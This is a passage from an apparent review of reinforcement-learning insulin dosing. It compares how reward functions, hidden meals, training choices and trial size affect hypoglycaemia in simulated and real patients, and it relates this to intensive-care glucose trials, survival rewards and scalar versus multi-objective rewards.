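Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous dose and $\lambda$ is the share of active insulin that remains after one step. This agent scored about as well as the second agent, and none of its test episodes ended in low blood glucose.

The experiment is good evidence that missing information can cause lows under an unchanged reward, but it left out sensor noise and used only one patient, adult#009, who also had the most catastrophic failures in Fox and colleagues' work. The third agent only gave the smallest dose available, 1 unit. Basu and colleagues suspect that 2 units, or more frequent doses, might have caused lows, so the agent may have kept to 1 unit partly because the available doses were so coarse.

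Newer work uses the same idea alongside other safeguards. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) gives its agent a running estimate of active insulin, starts training with a rule-based teacher, and blocks insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling dangerously. Good results from the whole system don't show how much the estimate contributes.

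### A change of timing, and four other changes

Viroonluecha and colleagues dealt with delay by making the agent wait longer between observations. Their first agents kept patients within the stopping limits for about ten hours at best. Their final agents completed all 600 ten-day test runs and kept glucose in range about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers call the longer interval the key to this improvement, but they also changed four other things.

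| | First tests | Final agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time between observations | 3 minutes | 15 minutes for children, 45 for adults, 30 or 60 for adolescents (the paper gives both) |
| Glucose that ends a training episode | Below 70 or above 350 mg/dL | Below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |
| Glucose that earns a point | 70 to 350 mg/dL | 70 to 180 mg/dL |
| Length of training | 1 million steps | 25 million steps |
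| Recurrent network | None, or 10 memory cells | Two layers of 128 memory cells |

No reported run isolates any of these changes. The wider stopping limits could explain much of the improvement by themselves, since an agent whose episode ends at 70 mg/dL cannot learn to recover from low blood glucose.

The paper provides some evidence against simpler explanations. In the first tests, adding a small recurrent network made little difference, and replacing noisy sensor readings with true glucose did not improve learning. But better timing was not enough without a suitable algorithm and network. When the researchers retrained PPO and SAC after the redesign, each with and without a recurrent network, only recurrent PPO learned usable policies.

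### Meals that the agent cannot see

To test how much hidden information matters, Fox and colleagues trained an "oracle" agent that had the same Magni reward as their other agents but saw the simulator's complete state, including food still being digested. Median time above 180 mg/dL fell from 26.17 to 21.22 per cent. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell. Three-quarters of the oracle's runs had essentially none, while a quarter of the runs without this information had 1.8 per cent or more. Changing the reward usually trades lows for highs, but better information reduced both. The oracle also used a simpler network, so information may not account for the whole difference.

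Unannounced meals cause the most harm when the agent has also had little training on the patient. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested two kinds of SAC agent with the same reward. One kind had ample data from its own patient, while the other trained on several patients and then adapted to a new one with about six days of data. With ordinary meals, glucose spent no measurable time below 70 mg/dL under either kind, even when the meals were unannounced.

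The researchers then tested the agents on unannounced meals of 85 to 100 grams of carbohydrate, larger than any in training. All the agents had the same reward. The well-trained agents let glucose fall below 70 for 0.5 per cent of the time. The agents with little data let it fall below 70 for 10.3 per cent of the time, nearly all of it below 54, and glucose went outside the range from 39 to 400 in a fifth of their runs. The standard deviation of the 10.3 per cent figure was 23.4 points, so a few patients probably had most of the lows.

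### Insulin from the rest of the treatment

In *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, the Tromsø researchers repeated their comparison of nine rewards after increasing mealtime insulin by 20 per cent, from one unit for every 30 grams of carbohydrate to one for every 25. Under standard treatment, time below 72 mg/dL rose from 2.4 to 14.7 per cent, or more than five hours in each 36-hour run. That is over twice the figure for any of the nine agents in either comparison.

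The agents coped much better than standard treatment, and under six of the nine rewards there were fewer lows than before. The agents could cut background insulin, which standard treatment kept fixed. Larger meal doses also flatten the peaks after meals, so the agents probably had less need to add insulin later.

| Reward | Below 72 mg/dL at 25 g per unit (%) | Rank at 30 g per unit (1 = fewest lows) | Rank at 25 g per unit |
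|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 0.08 | 3 | 1 |
| Hovorka | 0.09 | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Tight asymmetric | 0.15 | 1 (tied) | 3 |
| Gaussian | 1.44 | 8 | 4 |
| Risk | 1.57 | 5 | 5 |
| Absolute | 1.62 | 7 | 6 |
| Tight binary | 1.78 | 4 | 7 |
| Squared | 2.54 | 6 | 8 |
| Binary | 4.86 | 9 | 9 |

The same three rewards led to the fewest lows at both meal doses, and the binary reward led to the most. The ranking of the other rewards is less reliable. The Gaussian reward moved from eighth to fourth, and the tight binary reward moved from fourth to seventh. Chance differences in training could have caused some of these changes.

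Tejedor and colleagues found a similar dependence when they randomly skipped one meal dose in ten. For one version of deep Q-learning, the share of time that the average glucose curve spent below range fell from 6.25 per cent to zero, with no change to the reward. The original low readings came from meal doses and background insulin together.

Simulators can also leave out treatment that would prevent harm. Fox and colleagues' virtual patients never eat sugar when their glucose drops, although most people would, so some of their fatal lows might have been minor episodes in real life.

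### Same reward, different training

Training with the same reward can produce both safe and lethal agents. Fox and colleagues saved a version of each agent after every round of training. Almost half of the test runs failed catastrophically with the last version, and nearly a fifth did with the version with the lowest average risk in a ten-day validation run. The failure rate was 0.07 per cent when the researchers first discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in validation, then chose the one with the lowest risk from the rest.

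A single validation run could remove so many failures only if most came from versions that drove glucose dangerously low in almost every run. Selecting by average risk did not remove these versions, perhaps because a death barely changes the average. By the earlier estimate, a one-hour fall to 10 mg/dL adds about 830 points of risk. If the patient then dies halfway through a ten-day run, the fall raises the average risk over the 1,440 steps before death by only about 0.6. The successful rule worked by adding a limit on low glucose, so the result is also evidence against using the risk formula alone to judge whether an agent is safe.

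The range of possible actions also affected the results. The network's output runs from −1 to 1, and Fox and colleagues treat every negative value as no insulin, so an untrained agent gives no insulin about half the time. When they removed the negative half for one virtual child, the catastrophic failure rate rose from 0 to 6.6 per cent. In a separate test on four difficult patients, they stopped scaling doses to each patient's needs, and median risk rose from 9.92 to 11.23.

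Varying the training data also reduced failures. On seven difficult patients, the failure rate was 2.05 per cent when every training episode used the same random meals and sensor errors, and 0.15 per cent when these changed between episodes. Most of the difference came from one patient, adult#009.

### Why small tests miss the harm

An ordinary test can miss the worst outcomes because they are rare. Fox and colleagues tested the agents they had adapted from one patient to another in 9,000 ten-day runs and found 20 catastrophic failures, a rate of 0.22 per cent. They found none in the 450 runs that used the first five test seeds, which set the random meals and sensor errors, although those runs covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment. At the overall rate, 450 runs would contain one failure on average, and none more than a third of the time.

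Shorter runs also had fewer failures, but the rate per day hardly changed. The three-day runs had 5 failures. They covered 30 per cent as many days as the longer runs, so the same daily rate would give about 6. The researchers concluded that longer runs have a higher failure rate, which is true per run.

Viroonluecha and colleagues had no failures in 600 runs and describe this as slightly better than Fox and colleagues' rate of around 0.1 per cent. But 600 runs without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5 per cent.

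Comparing two rewards takes far more data. A researcher would need about 21,000 ten-day runs for each reward to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new reward halves a failure rate of 0.22 per cent. Even this figure assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they cluster in particular patients and training attempts. Milder lows are common enough to measure with less data, so the Tromsø study could detect large differences in time below 72 mg/dL with 100 short runs per agent, though it could not have measured rare deaths.

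### When only the reward changed

However, several experiments varied only the reward. In the Tromsø study, low glucose differed by 6.7 percentage points between the safest and most dangerous rewards at the smaller meal dose, and by 4.8 at the larger one. Changing the meal dose moved the average of the nine agents by only 1.4 points. In that setting, the reward affected low glucose more than the meal dose did once an agent could adjust background insulin.

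The effect was much smaller for the well-trained agents in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Across ten virtual adults, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 0.8 per cent of the time with Kovatchev's formula, 0.4 per cent with Magni's and 0.3 per cent with the paper's own zone reward, a difference of at most about seven minutes a day. Still, glucose left the range from 39 to 400 mg/dL in 0.9 per cent of runs with Kovatchev's formula and in none with the other two.

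The algorithm can also change the size of the effect. In Viroonluecha and colleagues' first tests, PPO episodes lasted at least five times as long with the simple reward as with the risk reward, but SAC episodes lasted only 1.1 to 2.3 times as long. On the Tromsø group's simulated patient, switching between versions of deep Q-learning changed time below range by up to 6.25 points. That is about as much as changing the reward did in the earlier study, although the two studies measured low glucose differently.

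These results show that the reward has more than a minor effect on behaviour, but not that it is the only cause.

### Telling a bad reward from a badly trained agent

When an agent causes low blood glucose, either its reward scores the dangerous policy above safer ones, or the agent failed to find a safer policy that would have scored higher. A researcher can often tell which by scoring another policy on the same reward, without training anything new.

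The Hovorka agent spent more time in range than the Tromsø binary agent and had no lows, so it would have scored higher on the binary agent's own reward, ignoring discounting. Better training might still not have removed all the binary agent's lows, because the squared-error agent had the most time in range and caused many lows.

The same check leads to different conclusions in other studies. Overdosing lowered the score of Basu and colleagues' first agent, so its reward did not cause the overdoses. The risk reward that Viroonluecha and colleagues first tried was at fault, because an early death could score higher than good control unless the termination penalty was large.

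### An experiment that would separate the causes

Measuring each cause would take an experiment that crosses them, so that every reward meets every condition. For example, a researcher could train agents with:

- two rewards, Kovatchev's formula and Magni's, with the same termination penalty
- two algorithms, PPO and SAC
- two insulin delays, the simulator's normal one and one half as long
- meals announced or hidden
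- three virtual patients, with further tests on patients outside the training set
- five random starts for each combination

This makes 240 training runs. Stopping limits, training length and the choice of doses would stay fixed. The researcher would report time below 54 mg/dL and deaths per patient-day before and after discarding unsafe versions, so that discarding them could not hide a difference between the rewards.

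The training time helps explain why nobody in these studies did this. Viroonluecha and colleagues' computer trained four to eight agents at once, and each agent took seven to ten days, so 240 runs would take between 7 and 20 months. Simpler agents would make a pilot study practical. Basu and colleagues' two best agents took two and six hours to train for 10,000 episodes on one graphics processor, so 240 such runs would take between three weeks and two months.

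If Magni's formula led to fewer lows in every combination, a designer would have good reason to use it whatever the algorithm or delay. If its advantage disappeared when meals were announced or insulin acted faster, those changes could protect patients without a new reward. If results varied more among five agents trained with the same reward than between the two rewards, the designer should fix the training first.

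## What should the reward measure?

Even a perfectly trained agent improves only what its reward measures, which for insulin dosing is nearly always glucose. Patients care about glucose mainly because it affects how long and how well they live. A designer could instead reward survival, or account for cost, the daily work of treatment and the patient's own priorities.

Doctors also had to choose a treatment goal, long before anyone trained an agent to dose insulin. Many aimed for near-normal glucose, and large randomised trials have tested whether this helped patients.

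### Three trials of tight glucose control

Seriously ill people often have high glucose, even without diabetes, and the higher it is, the more likely they are to die. In 2001 doctors in Leuven, Belgium, published a trial that tested whether lowering glucose would save lives among 1,548 adults on ventilators, most of them surgical patients. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1*, 4.6 per cent of patients given tight glucose control died in intensive care, compared with 8.0 per cent given standard treatment. The researchers stopped the trial early because the standard group was doing worse.

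Tight glucose control soon became a target for hospitals. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how a US surgical care programme made it a quality measure, which hospitals then began to apply to non-surgical patients too.

Two larger trials had the opposite result. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports on NICE-SUGAR, which took place in 42 hospitals. ACCORD (2008) studied people living at home with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Its doctors aimed to lower HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, and ended the tight treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more people were dying under it. *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) provides the ACCORD figures for severe hypoglycaemia.

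| Trial | Patients | Target: tight / standard | Deaths: tight / standard | Severe hypoglycaemia: tight / standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven | 1,548 | 80–110 / 180–200 mg/dL | 35 of 765 (4.6%) / 63 of 783 (8.0%) | 39 (5.1%) / 6 (0.8%) |
| ACCORD | 10,251 | HbA1c below 6.0% / 7.0–7.9% | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) / 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) | 816 (15.9%) / 256 (5.0%) |
| NICE-SUGAR | 6,104 | 81–108 / 180 mg/dL or less | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) / 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) | 206 (6.8%) / 15 (0.5%) |

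Deaths are counted during intensive care for Leuven, within 90 days for NICE-SUGAR, and until the end of tight treatment for ACCORD. Severe hypoglycaemia means a blood glucose reading of 40 mg/dL or less in the two intensive care trials, and low blood glucose that required someone else's help in ACCORD.

NICE-SUGAR offers a rough check on the two glycaemic risk functions. Average glucose was 115 mg/dL under tight control and 144 under standard treatment. At those levels, Kovatchev's formula gives risks of about 0.02 and 2.1, so the risk is lower under tight control, even though more patients died under it. Magni's formula gives about 1.7 and 0.1, so the risk is lower under standard treatment. This is evidence for Magni's formula in intensive care, but it is little evidence about type 1 diabetes, which only 92 of the patients had.

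Patients with the same average glucose can also have different outcomes. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, another large trial in type 2 diabetes. Median HbA1c under tight control ended at 6.4 per cent in both trials. In ACCORD, deaths were 22 per cent more frequent under tight control than under standard treatment. In ADVANCE, they were 7 per cent less frequent, though that difference could be due to chance. The ACCORD patients started with higher HbA1c (8.1 per cent against 7.2), so their doctors had to lower it much further. A reward based only on final HbA1c would be the same for both treatments.

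Finfer and colleagues point out that a trial that targets one risk factor tests a whole treatment strategy, which can affect the patient in other ways. In NICE-SUGAR, patients under tight control received an average of 50 units of insulin a day, compared with 17 under standard treatment. Lower glucose was associated with better survival under ordinary care, but that did not make it a safe target for much more aggressive treatment.

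### Did low glucose cause the extra deaths?

All three trials had far more severe lows under tight control, so lows are an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths in ACCORD. A 2026 review, *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*, says that they "likely" were. But in Leuven, the tight-control group had more than six times as many severe lows and fewer deaths.

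*Hypoglycemia and Risk of Death in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Liu and colleagues, 2012) looked for a link between low blood glucose and death in the NICE-SUGAR trial. Of the patients with no hypoglycemia, 23.5 per cent died, compared with 28.5 per cent of those whose lowest reading was between 41 and 70 mg/dL (moderate hypoglycemia) and 35.4 per cent of those with a reading of 40 or less (severe hypoglycemia). After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate compared with patients who had no hypoglycemia was still 1.4 times as high for moderate cases and 2.1 times as high for severe ones.

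If the lows caused all of this added risk, the adjusted figures for each treatment group imply that severe lows would account for roughly 27 extra deaths under tight control and moderate lows for roughly 69. Together, these exceed the actual difference of 78 deaths. Moderate lows would account for more deaths because they were so common under tight control, where 74 per cent of patients had one, compared with 16 per cent under standard treatment.

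However, some of the lows were probably signs that a patient was already dying. Patients who had a severe low while receiving no insulin had almost four times the death rate of patients without lows, and half of those who died did so within about a day. Severe illness can lower glucose by itself. Adjusting for illness also considerably reduced the estimated effect of severe lows, and patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. They conclude that their data can't prove that lows caused deaths.

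Data from ACCORD suggest that severe lows were not the main cause of the extra deaths under tight control. Bonds and colleagues found that, under either treatment, people who had had a severe low were more likely to die than those who had not. But among people who had had one, the death rate was no higher under tight control than under standard treatment, and it appeared to be lower. Among people with no recorded severe low, it was about 21 per cent higher under tight control, a difference just short of statistical significance.

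Reviewers judged that hypoglycaemia had definitely played a part in only one of 451 deaths. They may have missed other cases, because they had to work from information such as prescriptions and earlier lows, and a fatal low during the night may leave no trace.

The trials are therefore strong evidence that aiming for near-normal glucose can kill some patients, but weak evidence about how it does so. If low glucose caused the deaths, a reward that penalized lows more heavily would have prevented them. If large doses of insulin or other drugs did the harm in another way, an agent could avoid every low and still cause the same harm.

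### Later trials in intensive care

The Leuven group had already failed to repeat its result before NICE-SUGAR. *Intensive insulin therapy in the medical ICU* (Van den Berghe, Wilmer and colleagues, 2006) tested tight control on 1,200 non-surgical patients. In hospital, 37.3 per cent died under tight control and 40.0 per cent under standard treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* reports that 18.7 per cent of patients had severe lows under tight control, up from 5.1 per cent in the first trial. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* reports that VISEP, a German trial, stopped after 488 patients with severe sepsis, partly because tight control caused too many lows.

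One explanation for the first Leuven result is that its patients received 200 to 300 grams of glucose a day through a vein from admission, which may have made high glucose more harmful and insulin more useful. The 2023 TGC-Fast trial tested tight control in 9,230 patients without early feeding through a vein, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight versus liberal blood glucose control results in similar ICU outcomes* reports. After 90 days, 10.5 per cent had died under tight control and 10.1 per cent under looser control. Severe lows were rare in both groups, at 1.0 and 0.7 per cent. Tight control can evidently be fairly safe when it causes few lows, but it didn't reduce deaths in this trial.

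*A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined individual records of about 14,000 patients from several trials. Tight control more than tripled the risk of severe low blood glucose, but death rates were similar, at 27.3 per cent under tight control and 26.8 per cent under standard treatment. The results are compatible with anything from a 4 per cent reduction in the risk of death to a 7 per cent increase. If severe lows often kill patients in intensive care, some benefit of tight control must have offset most of those deaths.

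The best glucose target differs even among health outcomes. In *The optimal glycemic target in critically ill patients*, Tanaka, Yatabe and colleagues compared four target ranges across 37 trials. A target of 144 to 180 mg/dL ranked best for preventing deaths and hypoglycaemia, while 110 to 144 ranked best for preventing infections and kidney injury. In TGC-Fast, severe kidney injury was also less common under tight control. Anyone designing a glucose reward for intensive care has to choose between these outcomes, even if the formula includes only glucose.

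### Survival as the reward

Glucose is popular as a reward because a sensor can measure it every five minutes and it responds to a dose within hours. The agent gets hundreds of scores a day, most of them related to recent doses. Survival is much closer to what patients want, but each patient provides only one result.

The dataset from Frost and Harris shows how little information survival gives an agent to learn from. It lets researchers reward either glucose or survival at five points between 1 and 28 days. It covers 12,209 patients and 376,310 decisions, and 91.4 per cent of the patients survived for 28 days. That leaves about 1,050 deaths, or one for every 360 decisions, and an agent would have to work out which of those decisions mattered, if any did.

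Discounting makes this harder. Frost and Harris, who based their agents' reward on glucose, multiply a reward's weight by 0.999 for every minute of delay in one version of their models. A glucose reading an hour after a dose keeps 94 per cent of its weight, but a survival reward 28 days later would keep almost none. To reward survival, a designer would have to discount much less or give the reward at the end of the insulin record.

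Deaths also have many causes besides insulin. In NICE-SUGAR, doctors had withheld or withdrawn potentially life-sustaining treatment from more than 90 per cent of the patients who died. An agent rewarded for survival would learn partly from these decisions, and from infections and operations that no insulin dose could have changed.

Researchers have gone furthest with survival rewards in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent on hospital records to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The agent gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not. Patients died least often when their doctors happened to give the doses the agent recommended.

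Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* why this kind of result can mislead. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. A policy that always recommends little or no treatment will therefore agree with doctors mostly on patients who were likely to survive anyway, so it will look good even if it is useless.

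They also warn that very few patients receive the recommended treatment throughout. Suppose doctors agree with the agent on 70 per cent of decisions, independently each time. Over three days of four-hour steps, they would agree on all 18 decisions for fewer than two patients in a thousand. An estimate of how many patients the policy would save can then depend on only a few patients.

Frost and Harris also criticize the four-hour steps that are standard in this research. Averaging over each window smooths out the events doctors were responding to and can bias the evaluation.

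These criticisms mostly concern the use of past records, so they also apply to glucose rewards. Desman and colleagues found that time in range was highest when clinicians had given the insulin dose that the study's model recommended. But patients whose glucose is easy to control need less insulin, so a cautious model would tend to agree with clinicians about them whether or not its advice was good. Still, researchers can quickly check whether a recommended dose controls glucose, while a mistake about survival could take years to discover.

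*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) combines the two kinds of signal by adding smaller rewards for improvements in organ function and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. This gives the agent more to learn from, but the designer again has to decide how much weight to give each proxy.

Survival is more useful for judging a finished policy than for training one. Tight control in NICE-SUGAR would have looked like a success if judged by glucose alone, and the harm was visible only in the number of deaths. Detecting a difference in deaths takes a large trial. The NICE-SUGAR researchers planned for 6,100 patients to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 percentage points in mortality, and they expected about three in ten patients to die. Deaths are far rarer among people with type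 1 diabetes living at home, so a trial would have to be much larger or longer.

### Cost and daily burden

A reward based only on glucose or survival leaves out the burden of treatment on the patient. In the ACCORD trial, patients under tight glucose control visited a clinic every two months, compared with every four under standard control, and tested their glucose two to eight times a day, compared with three at most. They were also more likely to gain over 10 kilograms.

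The price of insulin also matters, especially to patients who pay for it themselves. But the agent that saved money by under-treating its patient shows that price is a poor goal on its own.

Closed-loop systems take over some of the work of managing diabetes but add other tasks, such as announcing meals and answering alarms. In the simulations by Fox and colleagues, announcing meals raised the agent's median time in range by about an hour a day and cut median time below 70 mg/dL by about ten minutes. Many people would accept that trade, but someone who forgets to announce meals or is tired of doing so might not.

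An agent that can make requests of the patient needs an incentive to limit them. The shield described earlier, for example, at first recommended too many snacks. A small penalty in the reward for each request would discourage this. The size of the penalty would depend on the request and the person, since an alarm at 3 a.m. is a different burden from a snack at lunchtime, and some people mind such requests more than others do.

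### Can one number hold all these aims?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They note that one number can represent a weighted combination of several goals, as well as a dislike of risk. On this view, a designer who cares about low glucose, high glucose and sleep should score each one and add the scores with suitable weights.

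A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports part of this. If a person's choices between uncertain outcomes meet a few basic consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the option with the highest average. One condition is that a risk can be worth taking for a benefit if the risk is small enough. A patient who refuses any added risk of a severe low, however small, does not meet this condition.

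Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should score each goal separately. It can then learn several policies and switch between them when a person's priorities change. With a weighted sum, the designer has to fix the weights before training, and a good total can hide a bad result on one goal. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that some reasonable compromises are not the best choice under any fixed set of weights.

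### Two patients and a bedtime dose

Suppose two patients with type 1 diabetes each have a glucose level of 230 mg/dL at bedtime. One unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and the pump can give 2 or 2.5 units. Glucose later in the night follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, as in the earlier worked example.

| Dose | Average glucose (mg/dL) | Chance of being below 72 (%) | Chance of being above 180 (%) |
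|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 150 | 0.5 | 15.9 |
| 2.5 units | 130 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The larger dose raises the risk of a low by 2.2 percentage points and reduces the risk of a high by 11.1 points. It is the better choice for anyone who considers a low less than about five times as bad as a high.

The two patients choose different insulin doses, and neither is making a mistake, because their circumstances differ. The first lives alone and no longer feels the warning signs of a low, so he counts a low as ten times as bad as a high and takes 2 units. The second has early diabetic eye disease, wakes when her glucose drops, and has a partner who can give glucagon, so she counts a low as three times as bad as a high and takes 2.5 units.

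A single number can represent either patient's choice, which supports Silver and colleagues, but the two patients need different weights. If a designer trains one agent for everyone and treats a low as three times as bad as a high, the first patient gets a dose he would have refused. Most published glucose rewards have this problem because they use the same weights for every patient.

Giving each patient their own weight would solve the problem of choosing a balance between lows and highs. In the worked example, every average glucose level is best for some weight, so any compromise between lows and highs can be reached by choosing the right weight.

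That changes when the second patient also considers her sleep. Suppose that after taking 2.5 units she can set an alarm to check her glucose. With no checks, her risk of a low is 2.7 per cent. One check reduces it only to 2.2 per cent, because her glucose may fall afterwards. Three checks spread over the night reduce it to 0.5 per cent. She is willing to wake once but not three times, so she chooses one check.

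No fixed penalty per check leads to that choice. If the penalty is less than about 0.73 points of risk, three checks give the best total, and if it is more, zero checks does. That choice is the kind of compromise that Vamplew and colleagues say a weighted sum can miss.

A single reward could still produce her choice if it included a large penalty for the second check. The agent would then need to track how many times it had woken her, and the designer would need to know her rule before training. If each of the three plans had separate scores for lows, highs and lost sleep, she could compare them and choose one, then choose differently before an exam or a long drive.

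Separate scores do not determine which policies are safe enough to offer her, and training several policies takes longer than training one. The scores also cover only the outcomes someone thought to measure. Doctors in NICE-SUGAR could have scored low and high blood glucose separately and still not known about the extra deaths until they counted them.

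## Do the results hold for real patients?

Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has not been tested in a trial as large as NICE-SUGAR. Nearly all the failures and fixes described so far come from simulated patients or past records.

A reward that gives 54 and 250 mg/dL the same score does so for every patient, real or simulated. But how much hypoglycaemia results depends on what the patient eats, how strongly insulin acts on them and whether anyone checks the doses. Simulators represent these factors imperfectly or leave them out.

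Frost and Harris note that prospective trials of reinforcement learning in medicine are scarce. They cite three examples, and only one concerns insulin. The other two concern incontinence after prostate surgery and brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

### A trial in 16 hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues built RL-DITR, the system used in the insulin trial, from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its patient model learned to predict how glucose responds to insulin. Its policy learned to choose doses partly by trying them on the patient model, which took the place of a simulator. The patient model's predictions for the next day were off by 38 mg/dL on average, and by 41 at a hospital whose records were not used to train it. With an error of 38 mg/dL, a real reading of 60 could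 be predicted as 98.

The reward runs from −1 to 1. Readings of 69 and 30 mg/dL both get −1, and so does anything above about 219, so the policy has no reason to prefer a mild low to a severe one. (As printed, the formula has a misplaced bracket and would give −1 at every glucose level.)

A flaw in this reward could change treatment only slightly, because during training the policy also had to minimise the difference between its doses and the clinicians' doses. This goal had the same weight as the reward terms. In the test records, the policy's daily recommendations differed from the clinicians' doses by only 1.1 to 1.2 units on average.

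Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the system with 15 doctors on past cases, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

In the 2022 trial, sixteen patients with type 2 diabetes received doses from the system for five days, ate standard hospital meals and had no scheduled exercise. A doctor reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could reject them. Doctors accepted 90.2 per cent of them.

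Average finger-prick glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last 24. Time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

These are good results, but the trial had no control group, and people who enter hospital to get their glucose under control usually improve. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed from earlier data that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL), which is exactly how much the patients' glucose fell.

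The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harm. It treated sixteen patients for five days each, and the absence of severe lows in those 80 days is consistent with a true rate of up to one every 27 days. The adapted agents of Fox and colleagues had a catastrophic failure about once every 4,500 simulated days. At that rate, a trial of this size would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one. Doctors also rejected some doses, and if these included the dangerous ones, the trial could not show their effects because no patient received them.

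### Similar results without a reward

An overlapping team tested another system in the same kind of patient. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. The system uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict insulin doses from hospital records, and has no reward function.

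| | RL-DITR | XGBoost system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 23 |
| Days of treatment | 5 | 7 |
| Doses accepted by doctors (%) | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Average glucose, first 24 hours (mg/dL) | 200 | 204 |
| Average glucose, last 24 hours (mg/dL) | 155 | 142 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, first and last 24 hours (%) | 1.2, 1.3 | 1.1, 0.5 |

The XGBoost system did at least as well as RL-DITR, although its patients were treated for two more days and nobody compared the two systems directly. RL-DITR's results may therefore come more from daily adjustment and imitation of doctors than from its reward.

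*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later compared the XGBoost system with senior specialists. The trial randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to one or the other for five days. Time in range was 76.4 per cent with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The researchers had decided in advance that the system could be up to 6 percentage points worse and still count as no worse in practice, and the results ruled out a shortfall of more than 2.7 points.

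Patients spent 3.3 per cent of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the system and 3.1 per cent with the specialists. Time below 54 was also similar, and neither group had a severe low. Doctors reviewed these doses too, and accepted 752 of 760. The trial is good evidence that an algorithm supervised by doctors can match specialists in this setting, but it can't show whether a reward function is safe.

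### Reinforcement learning in type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes have also used reinforcement learning, though in systems that act less often than the simulated pumps. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of one such system. High-fat meals need more insulin and meals before exercise need less, but the right change differs from person to person, so the system tries to learn it for each user. A registry entry on Syfrah that appears to describe the same trial has a single group of participants, who injected insulin for four months with the help of a phone app that updated their dosing settings once a week. An agent that acts weekly can observe most of the effect of one setting before it chooses the next, so delayed effects are much less of a problem than for an agent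 that acts every five minutes.

A trial at the University of Virginia is closer to the simulated work. UVA (2025) announced that 16 adults would test a feature, trained by reinforcement learning, that adds automatic insulin doses to an existing closed-loop controller so that users don't have to do anything at meals. The participants use the existing controller at home for a week, then spend 18 hours under supervision with the feature and 18 hours without it, half of them starting without it. They then use the controller with the feature at home for a week while staff monitor them remotely.

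The supervised comparison totals 12 days of treatment per version across all participants. As sensible precautions for a first trial, it excludes some of the people most at risk, those who have had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year, and requires each participant to have a companion who lives with them or within about 30 minutes, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. A 2026 copy of the entry still listed the trial as enrolling. A follow-up, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, had not begun recruiting in April 2026.

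No trial has compared two reward functions in people. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials of artificial intelligence in insulin dosing up to July 2026. A trial comparing two automated controllers with different reward functions would have qualified. They found seven trials, including the one by Ying and colleagues. Another of the seven tested, in six adults, a small neural network that reproduces the doses of a model predictive controller almost exactly. That network has no reward of its own that could be misspecified either.

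Comparing rewards in patients would be hard, because researchers could hardly ask anyone to use a reward that they expected to cause frequent lows. In the most dramatic simulated result, the Tromsø group's squared and asymmetric rewards differed by 3.6 percentage points of time below 72 mg/dL. A trial with 25 people per group would be large enough to detect that difference if time low varied between people about as much as it did in the trial by Ying and colleagues.

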